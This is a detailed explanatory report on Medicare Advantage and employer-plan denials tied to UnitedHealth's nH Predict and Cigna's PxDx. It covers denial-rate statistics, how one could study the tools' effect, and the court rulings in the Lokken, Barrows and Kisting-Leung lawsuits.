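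The difference came from what CVS called "mistakes", meaning automatic approvals of requests that its staff thought it should deny. At the savings setting, the mistake rate was 5.2% for post-acute admissions and 0.5% for acute hospital admissions. An approval counted as a mistake whenever the staff disagreed with it, even if the staff were wrong.

The staff found no evidence that predictive software had caused Humana's denials to rise. They pointed instead to training sessions in late 2021 that stressed the cost of long-term acute care hospitals. Humana's denial rate for those hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022, an increase of 54%. But Humana had suspended some prior authorization requirements in 2020 because of the pandemic, and compared with 2019, the increase was only 7%.

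All three companies rejected the report in their replies to Fierce Healthcare. UnitedHealthcare said it mischaracterised the company's clinical practices and ignored CMS criteria that call for closer scrutiny of post-acute care. CVS said many of the documents were outdated or were drafts that did not reflect final decisions. Humana called the report partisan and "laden with errors", and said Blumenthal's staff had declined to correct mistakes it had pointed out. In these statements, the companies did not dispute the denial rates.

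### Why the rise does not isolate nH Predict

UnitedHealthcare denied about 48,300 more requests for post-acute care in 2022 than in 2020, according to the counts in the appendix. About 26,200 of the extra denials were for nursing facilities, 18,700 for rehabilitation hospitals and 3,400 for long-term acute care hospitals. UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either kind of hospital. If so, the model cannot have caused the extra hospital denials, which make up about 46% of the increase.

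nH Predict might have contributed to the rest. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate staff that the algorithm did not make decisions about admission to a facility. But according to notes in a naviHealth presentation from January 2022, a care coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement" while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare said the notes were wrong if they meant that the algorithm decided admissions. naviHealth's vice president has testified in writing that until May 2023, staff ran the model's report when they referred a nursing facility request to a medical director.

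Comparison with other insurers suggests that the model does not explain high denial rates. Humana has had a contract with naviHealth since 2017, yet its nursing facility denial rate was lower in 2022 than in 2019. CVS, which the Senate report does not link to naviHealth, denied nursing facility care more often than UnitedHealth or Humana in every year. Humana may have used naviHealth for a smaller part of the work, so the comparison is only suggestive.

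It is unclear from the timing how much naviHealth contributed to the rise in denials. The Senate staff call 2022 the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare, but the insurer's nursing facility denial rate had already risen from 1.4% in 2019 to 7.3% in 2021. NaviHealth had begun managing post-acute care for UnitedHealth's members in July 2019, so it may have influenced the earlier rise too. UnitedHealthcare also made other changes during these years, including to how it received requests and the software its reviewers used.

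More recent figures weaken the link further, because they suggest that naviHealth denied many requests without using nH Predict. UnitedHealth says naviHealth was no longer using the model for prior authorization in June 2024, the month the inspector general examined. That month, naviHealth denied 14% of requests for nursing facilities, while insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%. It also denied 68% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals and 73% for long-term acute care hospitals, according to Becker's.

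These figures all concern admission to a facility, but the main allegation about nH Predict is that it leads insurers to end stays too early. The Senate report has no denial rates for reviews of continued stays. In July 2026, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley asked insurers for the missing numbers (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*). In their letter to Humana, they requested the number of notices ending coverage in nursing facilities, the average stay before each notice, and how many patients appealed and won. They also asked how many of those who won then received another notice, and how soon. Answers from UnitedHealthcare would show whether experiences like Gary Bent's are common.

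### Which patients insurers refuse more often

Denial rates differ most clearly between people who already live in a nursing home and other patients. In June 2024, insurers and their contractors denied 40% of nursing home residents' requests for skilled care, compared with 11% for everyone else, according to HHS OIG. The inspector general did not establish why, and asked CMS to find out. Reviewers may find it harder to distinguish a resident's new need for skilled care from the help she already receives. They may also assume too readily that therapy won't help an older person with long-standing disabilities.

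NaviHealth's written rules on nursing home residents fit the pattern, but they ended in November 2023, and the inspector general's figure covers the whole market. The figure is evidence of unequal treatment in coverage decisions, but it doesn't show that a model was the cause.

A patient's chances of getting care approved also vary by insurer. For-profit companies denied 13% of nursing facility requests and non-profits 8%, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. Humana refused 72% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals, while 16 smaller insurers refused an average of 41%, according to the senators' letter. When patients appealed denials for these hospitals, one company reversed 14% of them and another 86%, with the rest in between, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term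 Acute Care*. Differences in patients' health could explain part of these gaps, but HHS OIG thought them wide enough for CMS to investigate.

Much less is known about income and race. The rules in force when the Senate staff wrote required insurers to publish a yearly analysis, starting in 2025, of how prior authorization affected members with low incomes or disabilities. The analysis did not have to break out results by service, so a large gap in nursing facility denials could be hidden in the overall figures, much as UnitedHealthcare's surge was. nH Predict is particularly worth checking because past stays that ended for lack of money could shorten its forecasts for poorer patients.

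### How to measure a tool's effect

UnitedHealthcare's internal test of its authorization model comes closest to comparing insurers' decisions with and without AI. Denials rose in the test, and the company itself judged that the extra ones were justified. A convincing study would need outside reviewers and a fair comparison.

A reliable estimate of how often denials are wrong would start with a random sample of decisions, approvals as well as denials, whether or not anyone had appealed. If 13% of denials were wrong, a random sample of 1,000 of them would normally give an estimate within about two percentage points. The roughly 470,000 appeals in 2024 leave a range of possible error rates almost 90 points wide, because patients and doctors chose which denials to contest.

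At least two clinicians with no ties to the insurer would then judge each case against Medicare's criteria, with a third to settle disagreements. They would see the file as it stood on the day of the decision, but not the decision or any forecast. Afterwards, they would judge the case again with any documents that arrived later. The first judgment would show whether the insurer's reviewer had made a mistake, and the second whether the patient had qualified for the care. Keeping the two apart would resolve much of the argument over what a reversal means.

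To measure nH Predict's effect, naviHealth could randomly assign some care coordinators to work with its forecasts and others to work without them. Randomly assigning patients instead would be less reliable, because a coordinator who saw forecasts for half her patients might apply what she learned to the other half. Researchers would follow patients through their stay and for some weeks afterwards, recording falls, returns to hospital and any care patients paid for themselves.

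They would also need to count wrongful denials per patient, not just the share of denials that were wrong. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients without the forecast, the insurer ends coverage for 100 over their doctors' objections and is wrong in 20 cases. Among another 1,000 with the forecast, it does so for 300 and is wrong in 45. The share of wrong decisions falls from 20% to 15%, so a study that examined only the denials would report that the forecast had improved accuracy, even though more than twice as many patients had lost coverage they were owed.

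UnitedHealth could run such a trial without waiting for a court or regulator. The company says nH Predict plays no part in denials. If that is true, withholding the forecast from half the coordinators should not change the number of wrongful denials.

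## Lokken v. UnitedHealth: a promise that clinicians would decide

The patients suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict now have to prove that the company broke one promise in its plan documents. UnitedHealth told members there that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care, but the plaintiffs say software made those decisions instead. They began with a much wider case and lost most of it because of federal Medicare law.

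### Seven claims under state law

The estates of Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff filed the suit in federal court in Minnesota on November 14, 2023, on behalf of themselves and other members in the same position. UnitedHealth Group filed its *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2024) in February. In April the plaintiffs replaced their complaint with a longer one with eight named plaintiffs from five states.

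According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the amended complaint accuses UnitedHealth of letting nH Predict determine how much care to cover, regardless of what the patient's doctor recommended. The plaintiffs also say employees had to follow the model or risk losing their jobs.

The plaintiffs brought seven claims, all under state law. Two were for breach of the insurance contract and breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty that courts read into contracts so that neither side can deprive the other of what it bargained for. The plaintiffs also claimed unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith, and brought three claims based on Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes. They asked for damages and a court order against the practice.

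### Why Medicare law threatened all of them

Congress protects private insurers that run Medicare plans from differing state rules. Under the Medicare Act, federal standards for these plans, known as Medicare Advantage, "shall supersede any State law or regulation", except laws on licensing and insurers' solvency. Until 2003, a federal standard overrode a state law only if the two were inconsistent. Congress then dropped that condition, so a federal standard can now override a state law even if an insurer could easily obey both.

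Federal standards already cover which services a plan must pay for, who must review a denial, how quickly the plan must decide and what notice it must give. Almost any lawsuit over a denial involves one of these subjects, and UnitedHealth argued that this was enough to defeat the whole case.

One possible argument against applying the clause was that it did not cover common law, which judges develop through their decisions and which includes most contract law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat safety case, the Supreme Court had read a similar clause as covering only statutes and regulations. Judge John Tunheim found the Medicare clause broader because it uses the word "any" and the Medicare Act does not preserve common law claims. The boating statute referred to "a law or regulation" and expressly preserved those claims.

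He therefore tested each claim against a 2021 decision of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Under that decision, a federal Medicare standard overrides any state law that regulates the same subject or frustrates the standard's purpose.

### The ruling of February 13, 2025

Before he reached preemption, Tunheim had to decide whether he could hear the case. A Medicare patient must normally finish the appeals process before suing, a requirement called exhaustion, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. They said they were challenging how UnitedHealth makes decisions, not the decisions themselves. Tunheim disagreed because their complaints all began with a denial.

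He excused them anyway, because patients who go without care during an appeal can suffer harm that later payment cannot repair, and because he thought further appeals would be futile. His view on futility relied on two allegations, which he had to accept as true at that stage. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins an appeal, and that it pays the few claims that get close to the end of the process so that none reaches a court.

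This part of the ruling may not hold. Courts also consider whether a lawsuit is separate from the claim for benefits, and Tunheim found that this one was not. The Eighth Circuit has not decided whether plaintiffs must meet that condition as well as the other two. UnitedHealth denies both allegations about its handling of appeals and still lists the unfinished appeals among its defences.

On preemption, the result depended on what each claim would require the court to judge.

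| Claim | What the court would have to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents | Survives |
| Breach of the implied covenant | The same promise | Survives |
| Unjust enrichment | Which medical payments the plaintiffs should have received | Falls |
| Insurance bad faith | Whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict, were reasonable | Falls |
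| Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes (three claims) | Whether UnitedHealth evaluated claims promptly, individually and by reasonable standards | Falls |

Tunheim permanently dismissed the five claims because federal regulations already govern their subjects. The Eighth Circuit had left states some room to fill in details where a federal rule is very general, but he found that the state statutes would add only a requirement of "reasonable standards".

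The two contract claims survived because the Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out a plan's terms, includes the sentence about clinicians and does not mention artificial intelligence. Tunheim reasoned that he would only have to read the company's documents and apply ordinary contract principles to decide whether UnitedHealth had kept its promise.

### UnitedHealth's objection and the June 2025 clarification

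Three weeks later, UnitedHealth's lawyer, Nicholas Pappas (2025), wrote to the judge asking for permission to challenge the ruling. His best point was that the sentence about clinicians closely follows a federal regulation. The regulation requires a physician or another appropriate health professional to review the decision when a Medicare Advantage plan expects to deny a request as not medically necessary. A court that enforces the sentence is therefore ruling on a subject that Medicare already regulates, which is the reason Tunheim gave for dismissing the other claims.

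Pappas added that CMS closely regulates the form and content of the Evidence of Coverage, so the document is not simply the company's own. He also said that courts in similar cases had found such contract claims preempted. Finally, he argued that the court could not award damages without working out how much longer each patient should have stayed in a facility, which is a coverage decision under Medicare's rules.

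The Clarkson Law Firm (2025), which represents the plaintiffs, replied that a party cannot use such a request to reargue the merits. On June 2, 2025, Tunheim refused to reopen the ruling but clarified that the contract claims cover only "breaches of EOC [Evidence of Coverage] terms".

His distinction between a state's rule and an insurer's promise is coherent, since a company can bind itself to do something a state could not order. The distinction is harder to maintain when the promise restates a federal rule. UnitedHealth still raises preemption as a defence, and an appeals court could accept it.

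### What the court will not decide

Since the clarification, the case no longer concerns whether any patient needed more care, including William Hull, one of the plaintiffs. In its latest answer to the complaint, UnitedHealth Group admits that Hull was hospitalized around June 30, 2023 after a cardiac arrest, that it refused him nursing facility care on July 24, and that he was hospitalized again four days later.

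The court will decide only whether nH Predict made the decision in place of clinicians, not whether that refusal was right. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth's coordinators had stopped using the model for prior authorization in May 2023, two months before the refusal. If that is true, Hull's estate could lose even with a strong case on medical need. Conversely, a patient who had fully recovered could show a breach if software alone had ended her coverage.

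The court also will not decide how accurate nH Predict is. The plaintiffs no longer have to prove the complaint's "90% error rate", the most quoted allegation in the case, because the contract claim depends on whether the model replaced the clinicians, regardless of its accuracy. The question of whether it is reasonable to use such a model at all was part of the bad-faith claim, which was dismissed.

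The plaintiffs say they also pleaded other breaches of contract. UnitedHealth replies that the case covers only the use of nH Predict in place of medical professionals.

### Whether a doctor's signature keeps the promise

Tunheim wrote in the opinion that UnitedHealth "denies any use of nH Predict". Pappas described a narrower denial, in which the company does not use the tool to make coverage decisions but does use it for other purposes that CMS permits. The dispute is therefore about what it means for a clinician to "make" a decision that software may have influenced.

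UnitedHealth's strongest argument is that its plan documents promise who will decide but do not restrict the information those people may use. A doctor who consults a blood test or a colleague still makes the decision. CMS's February 2024 guidance also allows plans to use an algorithm to help make coverage decisions, provided they follow the coverage rules. UnitedHealth Group has sworn statements that its medical directors decide each case without relying on nH Predict. The promise includes "clinical services staff", so a nurse's decision would arguably satisfy it. The company could say it does more than it promised by allowing only physicians to deny care.

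The plaintiffs' best reply is that the person who signed a denial may not have been the one who decided it. The full sentence in the plan documents says that clinicians decide "based on the appropriateness of care", and a doctor who signs a result without considering the patient has not done that. If managers required staff to keep to the forecast, as the plaintiffs allege, the clinicians were carrying out the software's decision. The implied covenant strengthens this argument, because a company may breach it by following the words of a promise while defeating its purpose.

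A medical director's signature alone probably would not fulfill the promise that clinicians would decide, and UnitedHealth doesn't rely on signatures alone in its defense. The plaintiffs would very likely show a breach if they proved that naviHealth's medical directors signed denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors did with PxDx, but they would probably lose if the directors read each file and reached their own conclusions.

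The difficult situation is one where a medical director never sees the forecast, but coordinators use it to help choose the date of his review. UnitedHealth admits that coordinators use it this way, and the choice of date can cause a patient to lose coverage. But a physician still makes the decision, so the contract claim looks weakest here. The plaintiffs would have to argue that a promise about who makes decisions also covers who or what prompts those decisions.

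Witness testimony may matter more than how terms are defined. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026), attached a list of their sources to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*. The list includes two former naviHealth care coordinators, a former naviHealth medical director, and more than 150 people who believe the tool contributed to their denials. Most of the former employees who spoke to STAT described the coordinators' work, but a medical director could testify about whether the forecast was on the screen when she decided a case and whether anyone expected her to follow it.

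### UnitedHealth's attempt to split discovery

In August 2025, UnitedHealth asked the court to divide discovery into two stages. The first would cover only whether the company had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors" to deny nursing facility care to the named plaintiffs. UnitedHealth would then ask for judgment without a trial. The plaintiffs would get evidence about other patients and call their experts only if the court refused.

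The proposal had some logic. If no software had decided any of these plaintiffs' cases, years of work on everyone else's would be wasted.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025) of September 8 rejected UnitedHealth's proposal to split discovery into two stages. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who manages discovery in the case, reasoned that the plan would save time only if UnitedHealth won at the first stage. If it lost, the plaintiffs would have to go through discovery and the same kind of motion twice. Elkins also expected endless argument over which stage a document belonged to, because much of the evidence about the eight plaintiffs is also evidence about the class. She noted that UnitedHealth had repeatedly resisted discovery and had first proposed the split almost two years into the case.

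UnitedHealth later said it had not meant to limit the first stage to the named plaintiffs, but the wording of its proposal, which Elkins quoted, did limit it to them.

Her refusal mattered greatly to the plaintiffs' chances of proving their case. A patient's file will probably contain a denial signed by a physician, with reasons that cite Medicare's criteria, whether or not the forecast influenced the decision. Evidence of a general practice is more likely to be in training materials, performance targets and managers' emails, most of which don't concern a particular patient.

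### The order of March 9, 2026

The two sides kept disagreeing about what UnitedHealth had to hand over. By February 2026 the company had produced more than 5,500 documents, totaling nearly 55,000 pages. The plaintiffs wanted more in seven categories, and Elkins ruled on each in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026).

| Category | UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
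|---|---|---|
| A. Policies and training | Policies and training for nursing facility claims since January 2017; all documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals; documents on compliance with general standards of medical practice |
| B. Development of nH Predict | Documents on how it works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions; the developers' names | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
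| C. Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings | The companies' value, revenue and profits |
| D. Investigations | Documents on government investigations of nH Predict or other AI tools used for post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| E. Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline since November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | The same records for other naviHealth employees |
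| F. AI Review Board | Documents on the board's oversight of nH Predict; its members' names | – |
| G. Notices ending coverage | Names and contact details of the staff who decided to issue notices to 300 patients; names of everyone who trains staff to use nH Predict | Names of the staff involved in other patients' notices |

A party in a federal lawsuit can demand evidence that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the case. UnitedHealth wanted to exclude all documents from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict. Elkins thought they were relevant because they could show what changed afterwards. She cited the Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care had more than doubled. That finding cannot show that the model caused the rise, but a judge can order the release of documents on much weaker evidence than proof of causation would require.

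The plaintiffs lost on the issue of rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals because they offered no evidence to contradict a naviHealth vice president. She had sworn that the company does not use nH Predict for those hospitals.

The plaintiffs did better on their request for documents about incentives. UnitedHealth had produced documents about medical directors and argued that other employees' records were irrelevant. Elkins also included records on care coordinators, to whom naviHealth's managers applied the 1% target for length of stay. Those records could show whether anyone lost pay or a job for missing the target, a point the company and its former employees dispute.

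UnitedHealth also objected to naming everyone involved in ending patients' coverage, because that would mean naming thousands of current and former employees. Elkins's compromise was the sample of 300 patients, but she did not specify how the two sides should choose them. If they choose at random and the staff's answers are reliable, the plaintiffs could estimate, to within about six percentage points, how often the forecast played a part.

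### Why the model itself stays closed

Elkins's brief reason for protecting the data and source code was that she was not persuaded they were relevant to the contract claims. This follows from the earlier rulings. If the question is whether a clinician or a computer made the decision, the plaintiffs need to know how people used the computer's output, but not how the computer calculated it. On the bad-faith claim, they could have argued that nobody can judge whether it was reasonable to use a model without examining it. Relying on a promise about who decides allowed the plaintiffs to continue their case, but it meant giving up their best argument for inspecting nH Predict.

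The order requires UnitedHealth to produce every document analysing nH Predict, so the plaintiffs should receive any study the company made of the model's accuracy. It would also be useful to learn that no such study exists. But the plaintiffs' experts cannot run the model on a patient's details, measure its errors, or check whether its database includes stays that naviHealth cut short. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, was therefore partly right to take the order as a sign that courts may require insurers to disclose the inner workings of such tools.

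The material UnitedHealth hands over goes to the plaintiffs' lawyers. The public will see only what the parties file openly or use at trial, and the case could settle first. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists a joint motion on keeping papers sealed in February 2026 and an order on sealing in July.

Even so, the suit has already put useful information on the public record. In trying to limit discovery, UnitedHealth gave a sworn account of how coordinators use nH Predict, when naviHealth stopped running it for prior authorization, and which facilities it covers. A journalist's questions had not produced statements that a court could punish the company for if they were false.

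The process is slow, however. The March order came 28 months after the complaint. It gave UnitedHealth 21 days to comply, and the court later extended the deadline without objection from the plaintiffs.

### Damages and the filed-rate defence

The plaintiffs' main measure of damages is what they call a price premium, the extra amount members paid for a plan because they expected clinicians to make the decisions. Suppose a member paid $50 a month, and an expert concludes that buyers would have paid only $45 if they had known about nH Predict. Her damages would be $5 a month, or $60 a year.

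Under this approach, the court would not have to decide how many days of care any patient needed, which answers Pappas's objection about damages, and it could use the same method for every class member. But the payments would bear little relation to the harm. In the example, a patient with a $10,000 nursing home bill and one who lost a single day of coverage would each get $60 for the year. The theory also works poorly for members whose plans charged no premium of their own.

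Alternatively, the plaintiffs want compensation for the harm from the breach. That could cover the $10,000 bill, but it would also bring back the question of which care UnitedHealth should have paid for.

On August 10, 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence against the price-premium theory. Under the filed-rate doctrine, a court may not award damages that would in effect replace a regulator-approved price with a different one. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to CMS, and their premiums come out of that process. UnitedHealth argues that a court would be setting a new rate if it ordered a refund of part of the premium.

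Riebel and colleagues answered that their clients accept the approved price as fair for the plan UnitedHealth promised and want the value of the part it did not deliver. They cited several insurance cases in which courts had drawn that distinction. In one, *Taqueria El Primo v. Illinois Farmers*, Tunheim had declined to apply the doctrine because the insurer had not disclosed the disputed practice to its regulator.

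They also objected that the request came more than a year after the deadline. They said UnitedHealth had known about the price-premium theory since 2023 and had told them in May 2026 that it planned to use the defence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) shows that Elkins granted the request on September 1, after a 41-minute hearing and without a written order. UnitedHealth added the defence to its answer three days later. Her decision allows the company to make the argument, but nobody has yet ruled on whether it is correct.

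UnitedHealth argues that Medicare law preempts any claim for the cost of the care the plaintiffs lost, and that the court has no authority over the rate if they instead ask for part of their premiums back. A court that accepted both arguments could find that UnitedHealth had broken its promise and still award the plaintiffs almost nothing.

The defence could also make UnitedHealth disclose more. If the company relies on CMS's approval of its rates, the plaintiffs have a strong reason to ask what it told CMS about naviHealth and nH Predict. They had already requested its bids from 2017 onward, including the data behind its estimates of how much post-acute care members would use. UnitedHealth objected in April 2026 and did not agree to produce anything. The plaintiffs say it later offered to answer these requests only if they accepted the new defence, and that they refused.

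### Where the case stands

As of September 2026, the court had not certified a class, so the suit formally concerned only the eight named plaintiffs. The proposed class consists of people who bought Medicare Advantage plans from UnitedHealth and, since November 14, 2019, "had benefits denied due to Defendants' use of nH Predict".

That definition creates a problem for the plaintiffs because, to determine who belongs to the class, the court may have to decide whether the model caused each patient's denial, which is close to the question the whole case is meant to answer. UnitedHealth argues that the patients' circumstances are too individual for a class action. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence of a common practice, and the documents on training and incentives are their best chance of finding it. Without a class action, few patients could afford to sue over a small share of a premium.

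The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for class certification. Fact discovery would end in March 2027, and motions that could decide the case without a trial would be due by July 29. The case would be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

These dates may have changed. When Elkins allowed the filed-rate defence, she moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence from September 14 to October 14, 2026, and told both sides to propose other extensions. She issued a new scheduling order on September 18, the latest major filing Georgetown Law lists. It is unconfirmed whether that order kept the December 2027 date. That date marks when the case should be ready for trial, not when a trial would begin.

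Many of the patients have died, and the case is still undecided. Hull's executors replaced him in the suit in July 2026, and a representative of Carol Clemens's estate had replaced her by September. Of the eight plaintiffs, only Glennette Kell and Darlene Buckner are patients still suing in their own names.

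## The suits against Humana and Cigna, and the problem of proving an algorithm was used

Patients have also sued Humana over nH Predict, and Cigna over PxDx, the system that refuses payment when the procedure code on a bill doesn't match an accepted diagnosis. Patients bringing such a suit have to allege, before they have seen any of the insurer's records, that it used its tool on them. Half the plaintiffs in the Cigna case lost their claims about PxDx because Cigna swore that it had not used the system on them.

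### Barrows v. Humana

JoAnne Barrows, 86, and another Humana member sued the insurer in federal court in Kentucky on December 12, 2023. According to Fierce Healthcare, they alleged that staff who did not meet nH Predict's targets faced discipline or dismissal. The *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) raised the number of plaintiffs to five and accused Humana of using AI "in place of real doctors". Barrows's estate has since replaced her in the suit.

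Most of the allegations against Humana match those against UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary naviHealth reviews post-acute care for Humana. Sharon Merkley says Humana denied her the same care seven times within 30 days, issuing a new denial whenever she won an appeal, and five more times after a hospital stay the following month. This is weak evidence about nH Predict, because a forecast made on admission would not explain a new denial about every four days. Her account fits better with the former coordinator's claim that naviHealth reopened cases as soon as patients won.

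Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings of the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky let four of the plaintiffs' eight claims go ahead in her *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), six months after Judge Tunheim's ruling in Minnesota. She called his opinion the most persuasive authority on preemption but did not follow all of it.

| Issue | Minnesota (UnitedHealth) | Kentucky (Humana) |
|---|---|---|
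| Do the claims depend on benefit decisions? | Yes | Mostly no |
| Unfinished Medicare appeals | Excused | Excused |
| Breach of contract and implied covenant | Survive | Survive |
| Unjust enrichment | Preempted | Survives |
| Fraud | Not claimed | Survives |
| Insurance bad faith | Preempted | Plaintiffs conceded preemption |
| State statutes | Preempted | Preempted (plaintiffs conceded two of three) |

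None of the Humana plaintiffs had finished Medicare's appeals process either. Tunheim had reasoned that a challenge to how an insurer decides is still a challenge to its denials, but Jennings read most of the Humana claims as complaints about a product. The members said they had paid premiums for an individual assessment by medical professionals and got an assessment by software, and Jennings thought they could prove that without showing that any denial was wrong. Most of their claims therefore did not have to go through the appeals process. The exception was a claim under North Carolina's unfair-competition statute, which alleged that Humana cut off care too early.

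Jennings also excused the Humana plaintiffs for not finishing their appeals, for much the same reasons as Tunheim. If a higher court disagreed, the plaintiffs could still argue that most of their claims never needed an appeal. But they could then seek only what they overpaid for their plans, because Jennings said a demand for the cost of lost care would have to go through Medicare's process first.

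A higher court might well disagree. Jennings quoted a precedent from the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Kentucky, that excuses unfinished appeals only if the patient would otherwise get "no review at all". She then applied an older three-part test without saying whether the plaintiffs met the stricter Sixth Circuit standard. Her finding that further appeals would be futile comes close to meeting that standard, since the plaintiffs allege that Humana pays the few claims that might otherwise reach a court.

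### Where the Kentucky ruling went further

The two courts reached different results on unjust enrichment largely because the plaintiffs described it differently. In Minnesota they said UnitedHealth had kept money it owed for medical care, so the court would have had to decide what Medicare covers. In Kentucky they said Humana had charged for a service it did not deliver, which Jennings thought she could judge from the plan documents. (One sentence of her opinion says that Medicare law preempts this claim, but her reasoning and her order both let it proceed.)

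In the new fraud claim, the plaintiffs say Humana hid its use of nH Predict from people who were choosing a plan, and that they would have paid less or gone elsewhere had they known. Humana replied that a company commits fraud by silence only if it has a duty to speak, and that any such duty here comes from Medicare law. Jennings did not answer that point directly. She relied partly on a 2002 decision that Medicare law does not displace every injury claim under state law, but Congress widened Medicare's preemption clause the following year. Of the four surviving claims, this one looks the most vulnerable on appeal.

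The contract claim has a different weakness. Tunheim cited a sentence in UnitedHealth's documents saying that clinicians make the decisions. Jennings adopted his reasoning and quoted his discussion of that sentence, but she did not quote a similar one from Humana. According to Humana's *Defendant's Post-Argument Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), one promise the plaintiffs rely on is to "work with" members' doctors to help members "get the most appropriate care". An insurer could arguably keep that promise while letting software make the decision. The plaintiffs also say that Humana's contracts allow only physicians to decide medical necessity, and their case will be much stronger if they can produce contract language that says so.

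Humana still argues that Medicare law preempts the remaining claims. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on preemption in *Ahmad v. UnitedHealth*. That case concerned marketing, not an algorithm, and the decision does not bind courts in Kentucky or Minnesota. It is most relevant to the fraud claim, which also concerns what an insurer tells people before they enroll.

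### Humana's denial and the present stage

In the parties' *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025), Humana calls the allegations "categorically false" and says physicians made every denial individually, using only Medicare's criteria. It adds that the proposed class probably includes millions of members for whom nH Predict was not used in any way, and that it was not used for at least one of the five named plaintiffs either.

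A plaintiff who wants compensation for a denial could lose if she cannot prove that the model decided her case. This matters less under the overpayment theory, which holds that members were harmed by paying for a promise Humana did not intend to keep. On that theory, a member is harmed when she pays her premium, even if she never needs post-acute care. She would still have to prove that Humana generally let the model decide, but not that it did so in her case. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone who bought a Humana Medicare Advantage plan, including people who never asked for post-acute care. The proposed class in the UnitedHealth suit is narrower and consists of people whose denials resulted from nH Predict.

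naviHealth, a subsidiary of a Humana competitor, holds much of the evidence. The plaintiffs have had to subpoena it, and it responded in April 2026 with objections, according to the *Joint Status Report* (2026) of July 10. By then Humana had handed over 14 batches of documents. Three former naviHealth employees, whom the plaintiffs' lawyers represent, had also produced documents.

The Kentucky court's scheduling order of July 2026 gave the plaintiffs until October 15, 2026 to ask for class certification. Humana's response is due by January 13, 2027 and the plaintiffs' reply by April 13. The order sets no trial date.

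### The legal claims against Cigna

Kisting-Leung v. Cigna, filed in federal court in California on July 24, 2023, concerns employer health plans, so Medicare law does not apply. The plaintiffs brought two claims under ERISA, the federal law on employer plans, and one under a California statute.

In the first ERISA claim, for benefits, members ask a court to make the plan pay for care that its terms cover. A member who wins generally gets the benefit, but not damages for any harm the denial caused.

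Members can also sue for breach of fiduciary duty. A company that decides claims for an employer plan is a fiduciary, so it must follow the plan's documents and act solely in the members' interest. A court can order a fiduciary to change how it handles everyone's claims, which makes this kind of suit the better way to challenge a system like PxDx, although it is a poor way to recover a particular unpaid bill.

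ERISA also entitles a member to specific reasons for a denial and to a "full and fair review" if she appeals. Under the Labor Department's regulations, whoever decides the appeal may not defer to the first decision, and must consult a qualified health professional if the denial was based on medical judgment. The denial notice must disclose any internal rule the plan relied on, or offer a free copy. These disclosures could help a patient find out about the PxDx list. But the "full and fair review" requirement applies to the appeal, and PxDx is used for the first decision, so a doctor who takes only a second to sign a denial does not automatically violate it.

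The third claim is brought under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows people to sue a business over a practice that another law forbids. Here the other law is a state rule that only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may deny care as medically unnecessary.

### The ruling of March 31, 2025

Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on the claims of six plaintiffs in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

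| Plaintiff | Claim for benefits | Fiduciary duty | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzanne Kisting-Leung | Dismissed: no plan term | Dismissed: no standing | Dismissed: no standing |
| Cristina Thornhill | Dismissed: no plan term | Dismissed: no standing | Dismissed: no standing |
| Amanda Bredlow | Dismissed: no plan term | Dismissed: no standing | Dismissed: no standing |
| Randall Rentsch | Dismissed: too late, no plan term | Survives | Dismissed: too late |
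| Samantha Dababneh | Dismissed: no plan term | Survives | Survives |
| Abdulhussein Abbas | Dismissed: no plan term | Survives | Survives |

All six lost the claim for benefits because they had not identified the part of their plan that covered their care. Kisting-Leung came closest. Her doctor had sent her for an ultrasound in August 2022 because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. The scan found a cyst, and Cigna's refusal to pay left her with a $198 bill. She quoted a Cigna coverage policy that called such scans medically necessary for women at increased risk. Drozd replied that the policy is a guideline Cigna uses to decide claims, not the plan itself.

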